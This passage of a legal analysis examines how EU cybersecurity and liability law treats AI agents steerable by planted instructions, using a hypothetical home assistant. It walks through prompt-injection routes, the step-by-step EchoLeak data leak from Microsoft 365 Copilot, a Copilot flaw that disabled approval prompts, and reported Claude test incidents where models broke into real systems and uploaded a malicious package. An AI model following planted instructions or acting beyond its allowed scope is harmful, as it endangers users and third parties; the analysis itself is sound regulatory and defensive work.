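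The deletion could still be an "incident", which EU law defines by its effect on data and services, not its cause. The Act's reporting rules cover incidents separately, so a manufacturer that has ruled out an attack still has to check whether the incident rules apply.

### The Claude incidents

Security tests of Anthropic's models produced more serious cases of misbehavior without an outside attacker. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued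 their tasks recklessly.

The Act would probably not have applied to the tests themselves. It covers what companies supply on the market, and the European Commission's draft does not count systems for penetration testing and red teaming (simulated attacks used to find weaknesses) as part of the product.

Suppose instead that a company sells an installed agent that tests customers' networks, and the agent strays into a neighboring firm's servers in the same way. The agent exploited vulnerabilities in the servers, but it is much harder to find a vulnerability in the agent itself. Its user gave it a legitimate task and no adversary took advantage of its poor judgment, yet it attacked the wrong target. In the Act's terms, the agent looks more like a cyber threat than a vulnerable product.

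One requirement in Annex I comes closer, which is that products must minimize their own negative impact on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. This would apply to an agent that knocks someone else's server offline, but apparently not to one that quietly copies the files on it. The Act therefore has a gap where alignment failures are most worrying, when a capable model does damage without anyone having tricked it.

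The following table gives the most plausible reading for each kind of misbehavior, assuming that the product is within the Act's scope.

| Misbehavior | Vulnerability? | Exploitable? | Actively exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection by a stranger | Yes | Yes, if it works in ordinary use | Yes, once reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission |
| Jailbreak that defeats an access control | Probably | Probably | Depends on who owns the system and whether the user counts as malicious |
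| Jailbreak that only yields forbidden content | Disputed, probably not | Disputed, probably not | Probably not |
| Unprompted misbehavior | Probably not | No | No |

Someone also has to find out which row a case belongs in. If the household's photos are gone, the owner sees the same empty folder whether a stranger's message or the assistant's own mistake was the cause. Telling the two apart requires a record of what the assistant had read.

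### Is the known vulnerability the whole class or each attack?

The European Parliament and Council's *Annexes to the Cyber Resilience Act* requires products, where applicable and based on a risk assessment, to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". It is unclear what this means for a model that follows planted instructions in, say, 1% of attempts, though it is fairly clear for a photo app with a faulty line of code.

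A flaw can be a vulnerability even if attacks on it succeed only some of the time. Security engineers have always dealt with such flaws. In a race condition, for example, an attacker has to hit a gap of a few microseconds between two steps of a program and may need thousands of attempts, but engineers still consider the program flawed. The Act also accounts for probability, since its definition of cybersecurity risk combines the likelihood of an incident with its magnitude.

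The European Commission's draft counts a vulnerability as known when a prominent public database lists it. It may also be known if a researcher has reported it privately, the manufacturer's own tests have revealed it, or reliable media have reported it prominently. If the vulnerability is the general susceptibility to injection, every manufacturer knows of it from several sources, including what OpenAI and Anthropic have published. A strict reading of the requirement would then keep every agent that reads strangers' mail off the EU market.

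If each working attack is a separate vulnerability, the requirement becomes almost worthless. Company A could train the model against every attack it had heard of, confirm that none still worked, and launch in compliance, even though an attacker could succeed the next day by rewording one of them.

The practice of vulnerability databases suggests something in between. The best-known list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives a number to each specific flaw in a specific product. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Security, who called the flaw EchoLeak, had found that a single email could make Copilot leak confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. It worked like this:

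1. The attacker sends an email with instructions addressed, in effect, to Copilot.
2. The recipient later asks Copilot a question about a related subject. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and writes data from the documents into the web address of an image.
4. The recipient's browser tries to load the image and thereby sends the data to the attacker.

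Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. The entry for the flaw covers one way that a stranger's text could make Copilot leak data. It cannot cover Copilot's general susceptibility to planted instructions, because no known fix makes a model ignore all of them.

CVE-2025-53773, another entry from 2025, follows the same pattern. Planted text could make GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, change its own settings so that it ran commands without asking for approval. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a separate catalog that describes types of flaw rather than individual cases, has included the general weakness since 2024, as improperly neutralized input to language models. The European Commission's draft names the CVE list, not the catalog of types, as evidence that a vulnerability is known.

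A weakness's absence from the CVE list is useful evidence of what engineers count as a vulnerability, but it does not settle what the law counts as one. Vendors often assign CVE numbers for their own products, and the CVE Program's rules tend to separate flaws by whether someone can fix them independently. A weakness that nobody can fix fits this system badly, so it may be missing only because of how the list works.

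Still, the route seems the best unit for the Act too. For the home assistant, the known vulnerability would be that text in an incoming message can reach the boiler controls with only the model's judgment in between. A knows this because it designed the product that way, even if it has never seen an attack succeed. A can close the route, for example with a temperature limit in the thermostat, but it cannot remove the model's general susceptibility. Treating the route as the vulnerability, rather than a single attack, also covers reworded versions of the message.

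Nearly every useful agent has such routes, but the requirement need not keep all of them off the market, because it applies on the basis of the risk assessment. Under the draft, manufacturers are to consider severity, exploitability and potential impact before deciding whether a product can go on sale. A route that lets a stranger change the assistant's jokes need not count for as much as one that lets them control the boiler. The Act's duties on handling vulnerabilities determine what the manufacturer then has to do about each route.

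### Two arguments that the Act does not fit

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that the word "known" has lost most of its value. The Act depends on a manufacturer being able to list a product's exploitable flaws on the day it ships, and on that list staying roughly right for a while. AI agents can now find a hidden flaw the following week, at a cost on the order of $100 per attempt. The product then becomes exploitable without having changed, while its certificate still describes what was known on the day it shipped.

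The paper explicitly leaves aside whether prompt injection falls under the Act and deals with AI as a tool for attacking other products. But its argument applies at least as well to steerable models. For example, Opus 5 did not change between Gray Swan's two coding tests, but the stronger attacker in the second made the first result look far too favorable.

Some of the paper's evidence is weaker than it looks. Mayoral-Vilches cites data showing that the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. The data covers 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits. It leaves out flaws for which no exploit appeared, so it cannot show how quickly attackers exploit a typical flaw. Mayoral-Vilches also works for Alias Robotics, which develops the kind of AI security agents that the paper recommends as the remedy.

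The conclusion that the certificate becomes invalid also goes too far. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities applies at launch, but manufacturers must keep handling vulnerabilities throughout the support period. According to Addleshaw Goddard, under the final guidance they should also regularly review whether new threats require new tests. The argument does show that a launch-day list of attacks is a poor measure of a model's security. It is weaker against a list of routes, because a stronger attacker does not create a new connection between the mailbox and the boiler.

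*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) argues more broadly that every element of Annex I requires precision, which language models are not capable of. In its view, they give wrong answers too often, and an error rate of more than a couple of percent is unacceptable in a system that handles thousands of queries per second.

A product that contains a language model may still be able to comply with the Act, because Annex I requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", not perfection. The requirements also apply to the whole product, and ordinary code can supply the precision that the model lacks. Ludvigsen is mainly concerned with developers who use language models to build or run security systems, and suggests secondary systems around the model as one solution.

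Within those limits the argument is good, and it applies to the home assistant more directly than one might expect. If only the model's judgment prevents a stranger's message from controlling the boiler, the model is working as a security system, whatever A calls it. Its error rate is then a weakness in access control, even if the same rate would be tolerable in a tool for drafting letters.

### The link to the AI Act

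The EU's AI Act has its own cybersecurity rule, Article 15, which requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The measures must, where appropriate, address attacks specific to AI, including inputs designed to make a model err. Ludvigsen remarks that several of these are hard technical problems and that it is unclear how companies will comply.

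Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act presumes that a product that is also a high-risk AI system meets the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the requirements of Annex I and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. A recital adds that the risk assessment for such products should cover AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and adversarial attacks.

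This is the best textual evidence that the legislature regarded manipulation of a model through its input as a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the presumption would make little sense if Annex I did not cover the attacks that Article 15 describes. The recital concerns only high-risk systems, but the Act defines a vulnerability the same way for all products. The reference to unauthorized third parties also fits the stranger's message better than a jailbreak by the user.

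For most agents, the link will matter only as a guide to interpretation. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in a listed area such as education or the administration of justice. An assistant that only sets the heating temperature would probably not qualify, but one that replaced a gas boiler's safety cut-off might.

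Gardhouse and colleagues note that the high-risk duties have also been postponed, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 depending on the type of system. For systems in the later group, the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act will apply almost eight months before Article 15 does.

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act does not extend to the accuracy and robustness requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The AI Act thus treats a model's own errors separately from attacks on it, much as the definitions in the Cyber Resilience Act do. If an agent deletes a folder by mistake, that is a matter of accuracy or robustness, but Article 15 does not cover it either when the agent is an ordinary home assistant, which is not high-risk.

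## What must a manufacturer do about a vulnerability it cannot remove?

The Cyber Resilience Act requires company A to close or narrow the routes by which planted instructions can cause harm through its home assistant, both before it sells the assistant and for years afterwards. It does not require A to make the assistant immune to such instructions, which no manufacturer can currently do. If the remaining danger is too great, A has to remove a feature or, in the extreme case, take the product off the market.

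### The risk assessment before sale

A manufacturer starts by assessing the product's cybersecurity risks. According to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), it may choose its own method, and the maker of a consumer product can typically plan for less capable attackers than a supplier of critical infrastructure. The assessment has to cover the whole product, its intended and foreseeable uses, and how long people are likely to use it. It may also include projections of how threats will change. Such projections matter a great deal for a steerable model, since a better attacker can make an unchanged model much less safe.

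Company A could first list every kind of text the assistant reads from outside the household, such as messages, attachments and calendar invitations, and every action it can take. It would then work out which text can lead to which action. For each risk, SCHUTZWERK recommends recording the threat, the control that limits it, evidence that the control works and the decision about any remaining risk. If the risk is that an incoming message changes the boiler's setting, the control might be a temperature limit in the thermostat. The evidence might be a test in which engineers send the boiler an extreme setting without going through the model, and the limit holds.

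A must warn customers about the remaining risk, because Annex II requires the user information to mention known circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. But a warning cannot replace a security control. According to SCHUTZWERK's account of the Commission's final guidance of July 2026, a product's intended purpose can include a protected environment only if that environment is real and documented. A vague disclaimer that passes an unresolved design problem on to the customer does not count. For example, the note "operate in trusted networks only" does not replace a login on a control panel. Telling owners not to let the assistant read messages from strangers would be even weaker, because reading the household's messages is one of its main functions.

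### Selling a product with a known weakness

Part I of Annex I in the European Union's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* contains the rule against known exploitable vulnerabilities. The rule belongs to a list that applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable". It is open to argument how far these words allow a weakness that the manufacturer knows about and has only mitigated.

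On a strict reading, they only let the manufacturer decide which requirements are relevant to its product. The Commission's FAQs give this reading some support, because they describe using the risk assessment to determine which requirements apply and call for a written justification for any that do not. If the rule applies, "without" would then mean "without any", so no agent that acts on text from strangers could be sold.

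The legislature probably did not intend that. The Act's list of important products includes smart-home assistants, which makes sense only if companies may sell them. But the assistants of the time mostly matched spoken commands to fixed functions, and the legislators may not have had language models in mind. Annex I also requires manufacturers to limit the impact of incidents, so the legislature expected some attacks to succeed, though perhaps only through flaws that nobody had found before the sale.

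The final guidance is better evidence against the strict reading because it addresses the point directly. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) explains that a manufacturer that finds an exploitable vulnerability shortly before launch may weigh a short delay in fixing it against the danger. A genuine reason might be that a slightly later release would fix other vulnerabilities too. Cost, commercial strategy and the company's appetite for risk are not sufficient. Freshfields noted on 1 September that the Commission would formally adopt the guidance only once all the language versions were ready.

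This flexibility suits a flaw that can be fixed in a few weeks. It helps A less, because no later release will make the model immune. A therefore has to argue that the risk is acceptable for as long as the product is on sale, not just until a fix is ready.

A has a better argument based on the word "exploitable". According to the Commission's FAQs, whether a vulnerability is exploitable depends partly on "whether compensating controls are already in place". If the thermostat has a temperature limit, the model may still follow a planted instruction, but an attacker can no longer use that instruction to overheat the boiler. On this argument, A would have no known exploitable vulnerability and would not need to rely on the opening words.

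This works for controls that block the harm, but less well for controls that only make it rarer. If B's training cuts the success rate of attacks from 3% to 0.1%, an attacker who writes to enough households will still succeed in some of them. The vulnerability remains exploitable in any ordinary sense, so A has to rely on the risk assessment instead. Annex I sets no acceptable success rate. According to SCHUTZWERK, the final guidance measures the remaining risk against a level of security appropriate to the product's purpose, its conditions of use and what is at stake for users. A rate of 0.1% might be appropriate where the worst outcome is a misleading summary, but probably not where it is a fire.

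A could also rely on the words "where applicable". Under Recital 55 of the European Union's Act, a requirement may not apply if it is incompatible with the nature of the product, and A could say that susceptibility to instructions is in the nature of a language model. This argument is too broad, since any manufacturer could describe its product's main weakness as part of its nature. The recital's examples are products that have to follow an outdated interoperability standard, which is a constraint from outside the product. Even when a requirement does not apply, the manufacturer has to address the risk by other means.

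Most plausibly, a manufacturer would be allowed to sell an agent with a steerable model if ordinary software blocks the serious harms and the remaining ones are minor or very unlikely. The home assistant in the invented case would probably fail this test. It relied only on the model's judgment to stop a stranger's message from controlling the boiler, although a simple temperature limit would have prevented the fire.

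The rule applies when the manufacturer places a product on the market. In the Commission's example, a shop may still sell a laptop that was on its shelves when someone discovered a flaw, though the manufacturer may have to supply an update when the buyer starts using it. But A could not keep shipping new units unchanged after learning of a dangerous route, because it would be placing each one on the market with a known vulnerability.

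### Duties during the support period

Part II of Annex I covers how manufacturers handle vulnerabilities after the sale. A must meet all of Part II's requirements throughout the support period and cannot use the risk assessment to drop any of them. The support period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product and last at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. For a home assistant sold in 2028, A's duties would normally continue until at least 2033.

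Several of these duties work differently when a vulnerability is permanent:

- **Documentation.** A has to record vulnerabilities and keep a software bill of materials, which is a list of the product's components. The list might show which version of B's model the assistant uses, but not that incoming messages can reach the boiler controls. A has to record that separately.
- **Testing.** A has to test the product's security effectively and regularly. Repeating a fixed list of old attacks would reveal little, and a test from before B updated its model may no longer describe the product.
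- **Disclosure.** A has to publish information about vulnerabilities it has fixed, once an update is available. For a weakness that A never fixes, this duty may never begin. Customers then depend on the warnings in the user information and on A's separate duty to inform them about vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.
- **Updates.** Security updates must be free for consumers and, where technically feasible, separate from updates that change functions. Retraining usually alters how a model behaves in other ways too, so A often cannot separate the two. The Commission's FAQs allow a combined update in such cases, and give the example of a PDF reader whose safer version rejects some files that the old one opened.

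A also depends on B, which has no duties under the Act for a model that it only rents out as a service. Under the FAQs, if a component's developer does not help, the manufacturer should disable the affected functions, replace the component or write a patch itself. A cannot patch parameters it has no access to, so it can only disable the functions or replace the model. The same applies if B retires the model after two years, because A's support period continues.

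The *CRA draft guidance*, the Commission's March version, suggests that manufacturers obtain contractual guarantees from cloud providers, including assurances that the providers handle vulnerabilities adequately. It also encourages manufacturers to ask for notice of changes. A could use such a contract to require B to give notice before replacing the model and time to test the new one.

### What "remediate" means without a patch

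Part II of the Annex requires manufacturers to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", in relation to the risks they pose. It also requires update mechanisms that ensure vulnerabilities are "fixed or mitigated" in a timely manner, so the legislature evidently accepted that some vulnerabilities would only be mitigated. This weakens the argument that a vulnerability that still exists has not been remediated in the everyday sense of being put right.

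The Commission takes the same view in its FAQs, though these do not represent its official position. They state that manufacturers do not have to patch every vulnerability and can instead, depending on the risk, describe a workaround, revise the manual or explain how to disable a feature. The FAQs give three examples. If a smart home hub has a flaw that lets remote attackers run their own code and control other devices, the manufacturer may have to provide a patch immediately. If a router contains a faulty library function that it never uses, the manufacturer may simply document the flaw and remove the library in the next regular release. If an office printer has a flaw that an attacker can use only by taking the printer apart and soldering wires to it, documentation and advice may be enough.

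The home assistant is most like the hub, since a stranger can use it to control other devices remotely. The danger calls for an equally quick response, but A has no patch to send. It can use one or more of four kinds of measure.

| Measure | Example in the home assistant | What it achieves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a tool | The thermostat limits the boiler's temperature, and deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days | Prevents the overheating and the permanent loss of photos, however the attacker words the message | The owner cannot exceed the limits either |
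| Add a confirmation step | The owner approves every payment to a new account | Stops the €3,000 payment if the owner checks the details | Owners who receive too many requests approve them by habit |
| Retrain the model | B trains the model against this attack and similar ones | Makes successful attacks rarer on every route | Some attacks still work, and A depends on B |
| Withdraw a feature | The assistant no longer controls the boiler | Closes the route completely | Customers lose something they paid for |

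Withdrawing a feature can be a good remedy. The FAQs describe a product that offers the same function through several interfaces, one of which is vulnerable. The manufacturer may decide that it has to disable that interface, and the update that does so counts as a security update.

"Without delay" also affects the order of the measures. Company A could disable boiler control within hours of confirming the attack, install a temperature limit over the following days and then restore the feature. Retraining would come later because it takes longer and B has to do it, and A could hardly justify leaving the boiler exposed until then. Retraining is still worth doing because it also helps against attack routes that A has overlooked.

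A cannot rule out some harms without giving up the function that allows them. For example, a summary may deceive the user by repeating a stranger's false claim. A can label the source of the claim and ask B to retrain the model, but if it keeps summaries, it will probably have to accept some risk.

ENISA's *Secure by Design and Default Playbook* (2026), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers how a manufacturer decides what to do about a vulnerability. As Freshfields describes it, the manufacturer assesses severity, exploitability and exposure, then chooses to fix the vulnerability now, mitigate it, accept it for a defined period, or defer the fix with documented reasons. The manufacturer records the reasoning, a responsible person and a review date for each decision, and tracks accepted risks until a release resolves them.

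ENISA assumes in its options that a fix will eventually come. Since no release will resolve the model's susceptibility, A would have to mitigate it, accept the remaining risk for perhaps six months and then decide again. That is still better than accepting the risk once and never revisiting the decision. At each review A would have to consider whether attackers had improved, whether B or a competitor now offered a more resistant model, and whether a previously impractical restriction had become feasible. The playbook is not binding, but a manufacturer that never held such a review would find it harder to show that it based its decision on the risk.

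A also needs to know whether a remedy turns the assistant into a legally new product. It does if it is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects the product's compliance with Part I of Annex I or alters its intended purpose. A would then need a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the Act's requirements. SCHUTZWERK reports that an ordinary security update generally does not count if it reduces risk and leaves the purpose unchanged. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* reports that the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the final text partly for this reason. However, A would probably need a new assessment if the retrained model could also unlock the front door.

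The March draft treated changes by an outside cloud provider differently. Even a major change to the provider's service would not be a substantial modification of the manufacturer's product, because the manufacturer is not responsible for that service. B could replace the whole model without triggering a new assessment of the assistant, although little else could change the assistant's behavior as much. A might still have to revise its risk assessment and controls.

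### The reporting timetable

A must report a vulnerability in its product once it becomes aware that attackers are exploiting it. The European Union's page on the reporting rules lists three deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report 14 days after a corrective measure is available. According to SCHUTZWERK, a manufacturer becomes aware when its initial assessment establishes with reasonable certainty that someone is actively exploiting the vulnerability in its own product. A suspicion does not count as awareness, but A must investigate it without delay.

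For the home assistant, the timetable might look like this:

1. **Monday, 6 March 2028, 9:00.** A customer complains that the assistant has deleted the family's photos. This could be an attack or the assistant's own mistake, so the deadlines do not start yet.
2. **Tuesday, 7 March, 15:00.** A's engineers find the same hidden instructions in the records of several households and confirm that the assistant followed them. A is now aware.
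3. **Wednesday, 8 March, 15:00.** The early warning is due.
4. **Friday, 10 March, 15:00.** The full notification is due, 72 hours after A became aware, not 72 hours after the early warning.
5. **Monday, 13 March.** A releases an update that limits the boiler's temperature, makes deleted files recoverable and requires approval for new payees.
6. **Monday, 27 March.** The final report is due.

Under Article 14, a "corrective or mitigating measure" starts the 14-day period for the final report, though many summaries mention only a fix or a corrective measure. The difference matters for a steerable model. If only a correction started the period, A would never owe a final report on a weakness it could never correct. Because a mitigating measure also counts, the update of 13 March is enough to start the 14 days.

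A submits its reports through a single platform run by ENISA. They go to the national computer security incident response team of the country where A has its main establishment and, as a rule, to ENISA at the same time. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) points out that the version of the platform that opened in September 2026 does not record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability. A therefore has to keep its own evidence that it became certain only on Tuesday afternoon.

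It also needs records of what the assistant read and did. Annex I requires products to record relevant internal activity, but users can opt out. If a household has opted out, A may never find out why the photos disappeared.

A must also inform the affected users. If it does not do so in time, the response teams may inform them instead. A warning is particularly useful while no update is available, because an owner who knows about the attack can at least disconnect the assistant from the boiler.

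A would not have to report an attack it knew about only from a researcher's bug bounty submission, though it could do so voluntarily. If the assistant had deleted the photos by mistake, A would probably not have to report that either. The Act separately requires manufacturers to report "severe incidents", but Recital 68 describes these as incidents that affect the manufacturer's development, production or maintenance processes in a way that increases the risk to users. An attacker who slipped malicious code into A's updates would cause such an incident.

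The stranger's message might also work on assistants that other companies have built on B's model. According to the Commission's FAQs, each manufacturer must report an exploited vulnerability in its own product, even if the vulnerability comes from a shared component. The component's developer must also report it, but only if the developer has placed the component on the market. B only rents out access to its model, so it doesn't have to report the vulnerability. Yet B may be the only company that can see the same attack across all these products.

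### Whether each new attack needs a new report

Suppose that in April someone rewords the message and it works again. The FAQs do not cover repeated attacks on a weakness that the manufacturer has already reported. Article 14 requires manufacturers to report an actively exploited vulnerability, not each exploitation of it, so whether the manufacturer must report again depends on what counts as one vulnerability.

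If the reportable vulnerability is the model's general susceptibility, the manufacturer reports it only once and the authorities learn very little. If each message that works counts as a separate vulnerability, an attacker who rewords messages automatically could oblige the manufacturer to file hundreds of nearly identical reports a week.

Here too, it is better to count vulnerabilities by the route from outside text to a harmful action. If A were still dealing with an email that overheats the boiler, a reworded version would not need a new report, though A should mention it in any later report on the original. A calendar invitation that unlocks the front door would need its own report, because both the way in and the harm are new.

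A should probably also file a new report if an attack defeats a measure that it has already reported as its remedy, because the authorities are then relying on information that is no longer true. Security engineers do something similar with ordinary flaws, and usually give a new CVE number to a vulnerability that remains because a patch was incomplete. None of this is settled, but filing an unnecessary report takes little effort. SCHUTZWERK cites the BSI as saying that registering and submitting a report takes a few minutes.

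A manufacturer must keep reporting after the support period, but it no longer has to handle vulnerabilities. If A supports the assistant until 2033 and attackers exploit it in 2035, A has to tell the authorities, but Part II does not require it to do anything about the vulnerability. Years of patches may have removed most of an ordinary product's known flaws by then, but the assistant's model would still be steerable, and attackers would have had seven years to practice exploiting it.

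### Withdrawal, recall and fines

Under Article 13(21), a manufacturer that knows or has reason to believe that its product does not conform to Annex I must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, "as appropriate". A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall brings back units that customers already have. The manufacturer makes the first decision, without waiting for an order, and breaches the Act if it does nothing.

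The Commission expects recalls over vulnerabilities to be exceptional. In its FAQs, it describes a case where a vulnerability poses a very significant risk and the manufacturer cannot adequately remedy it, particularly in hardware, so the product cannot be brought back into conformity. The lack of a patch does not by itself turn the duty to correct into a duty to withdraw or recall the product; mitigation must also have failed.

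Company A can usually avoid that point because it can disable functions remotely. An assistant that no longer controls the boiler is less useful, but it does not have to go back to the factory. Company A would have fewer options if it had built the boiler control into a device it could not update, or if the product depended entirely on the dangerous route. An agent that only pays bills arriving by email is of little use once the manufacturer stops it from acting on emails. If confirmation steps and payment limits did not reduce the risk enough, the manufacturer would have to stop selling it.

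If A does too little, the national market surveillance authorities can step in. Under Article 54, an authority evaluates a product if it has sufficient reason to suspect a significant cybersecurity risk. If the product breaks the rules, the authority can require the manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall it, and if the manufacturer does not comply, the authority can restrict or prohibit sales. Under Article 57, authorities can demand measures even for a product that complies with the Act, if it presents a significant cybersecurity risk and also endangers, for example, people's health or safety. An assistant that can start a fire could fall under this provision even if A had complied with the Act.

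The Act's highest fines apply to breaches of Annex I and of Articles 13 and 14. They can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €4 billion could face a fine of up to €100 million. The existence of a vulnerability is not enough for a fine; there must be a breach. A would be in a weak position if it had known about the route to the boiler in March and left it open until June because the feature was selling well. It would be in a much stronger position if it had closed the route within days, even if some owners had opted out of updates, because the Act does not make manufacturers responsible for updates that users choose not to install.

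No authority can have imposed such a fine yet, because the Act's provisions on enforcement and penalties apply only from 11 December 2027. The reporting duty is already in force, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether any reports concern prompt injection, because the reporting platform is designed to keep notifications confidential, especially when no security update is available. ENISA is supposed to add vulnerabilities to a public European database once manufacturers have fixed them and agreed to the disclosure, so a permanent weakness may never appear there.

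### Technical standards

Annex I uses general terms such as "appropriate" and "effective", which technical standards are meant to make concrete. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, the authorities presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard. The Journal had not cited any standards for the CRA as of 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

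In June, the European Commission was finishing its third assessment of the general standard on security principles and risk management, according to its *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026). The standard on handling vulnerabilities was still under discussion, and the Commission hoped to resolve the remaining comments quickly because of the standard's strategic importance. Its draft calls for more frequent testing of higher-risk products, according to iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*.

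The delay matters to A because it cannot certify the assistant on its own without a recognized standard or scheme to apply. It has to involve a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has authorized to assess products. The body can examine the design and test a sample, or it can assess A's whole quality control system. The Commission considers the second option better suited to products with frequent updates, which would include most AI agents. Either way, the notified body would have to judge whether A had done enough about prompt injection without a harmonised standard to guide it.

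ETSI, one of the European standards bodies, published a standard for AI security, EN 304 223, around the beginning of 2026. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, and addresses indirect prompt injection. It builds on a British government code of practice from 2025, under which a developer that cannot resolve a security threat must tell the company operating the system, which must then tell its users. This rule would suit A and B well, because B would have to be open about what its training could not prevent. But EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard for the CRA, so following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

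ENISA's playbook is closer to a working checklist. According to IBF Solutions' *ENISA*, it has 22 principles, each with recommended measures, minimum evidence and criteria that a product must pass before release, and an appendix links the principles to Annex I. One is least privilege, which is also one of the better protections against a deceived model. Pass-or-fail criteria work well for a thermostat limit, which either holds or does not. To apply them to a model's resistance to injection, someone first has to decide how strong the test attacker should be, how many attempts it gets and how many successes are too many. Anthropic's two coding tests of the same model gave such different results that a model could pass or fail depending on the attacker alone.

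The Commission is also preparing guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act fit together, including their rules on security and incident reporting. In June it was tentatively aiming to adopt the guidance by the end of 2026.

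## When is a steerable AI product defective under EU liability law?

A court would probably find the home assistant defective because a stranger's message could overheat the boiler and company A could easily have prevented that. It is harder to say whether an assistant is defective when A could have prevented the harm only by removing a useful feature. No court has yet applied the Product Liability Directive (PLD) to a language model, because it covers only products placed on the market from December 2026.

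### Products, services and information

Article 4 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly includes software in its definition of a product. Recital 13 lists AI systems as an example and covers software whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. (Recitals are a directive's introductory paragraphs, which help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them.) The directive can therefore cover a chatbot on a website, which the Cyber Resilience Act generally does not.

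Services as such remain outside the PLD. The directive treats "software as a service" as a product and a genuine service as something else, without saying where one ends and the other begins. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a paper by law professors from several European countries, proposes asking who primarily uses the software. It offers four criteria:

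1. Who chooses this software for the task over other means?
2. Who decides when and how often it runs?
3. Who enters the prompts, commands or other data?
4. Who mainly checks the output?

The paper compares this to driving your own car, where you do all four things yourself, and taking a taxi, where the company and its driver do them. A hospital that examines a patient's tissue with medical AI is providing a service to the patient. Someone who uploads a photo of a mole to a skin cancer app or asks a companion chatbot for advice is using a product.

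The home assistant is probably a product too, since the household chose it, gives it instructions and reads its answers. But the criteria fit an agent less well than a chatbot, because the assistant reads messages as they arrive, nobody checks its commands before it sends them, and in the attack the decisive text came from a stranger. Still, nobody at A takes over the taxi driver's role. The European Law Institute calls its proposal tentative until the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rules on the question.

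If a court regarded the remote part of the assistant as a service, the PLD could still apply, because it treats a "related service" as a component of the product. A related service is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. Recital 17 gives the example of a voice assistant that controls other products. Company B's rented model probably qualifies as a component, because A itself built it into the assistant. A weakness in the model can therefore make A's product defective, even though the model is probably not part of the product under the CRA.

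Information is not a product either. In its *Krone* judgment of 2021, the CJEU refused to hold a newspaper publisher liable as a manufacturer for printing harmful health advice. The European Law Institute would extend this to software that displays someone else's text, but not to text that the software generates. In its example, a recipe says to leave a horseradish poultice on for eight hours instead of eight minutes, and a reader who follows it gets a skin irritation. The platform is not liable under the PLD if it displayed another user's post containing the typo, but it is liable if its AI wrote the recipe. A summary by the home assistant that repeats a stranger's false claim falls between the two, but is probably closer to generated text because the model selected and reworded the content.

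### The safety people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. Under Recital 30, the relevant expectations are those of the public at large, not of the particular person who was hurt. Because the test is what people are "entitled" to expect, a court has to decide what they may reasonably demand, and a survey of their actual expectations would not settle the matter. The test concerns safety, not usefulness, so dull writing alone does not make an assistant defective.

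The court must consider all the circumstances, including the nine kinds listed in Article 7. One is reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. Recital 31 mentions children, and people who lose concentration while operating machinery. An owner who approves the fortieth request of the day without reading it behaves much like a distracted machine operator, so A should design for such owners. An adult who spends an evening jailbreaking the assistant to get a drug recipe is harder to include, because the recital covers only misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances".

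The court must also consider how other products can foreseeably affect this one. The European Law Institute takes this to include protection against harmful influence from other software, such as corrupt data. A message with planted instructions fits that description fairly well.

Another circumstance is the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm that behavior causes. The law firm Pinsent Masons concludes in *Revised EU product liability regime expands to AI software providers* that unpredictability will not be a defense for AI developers.

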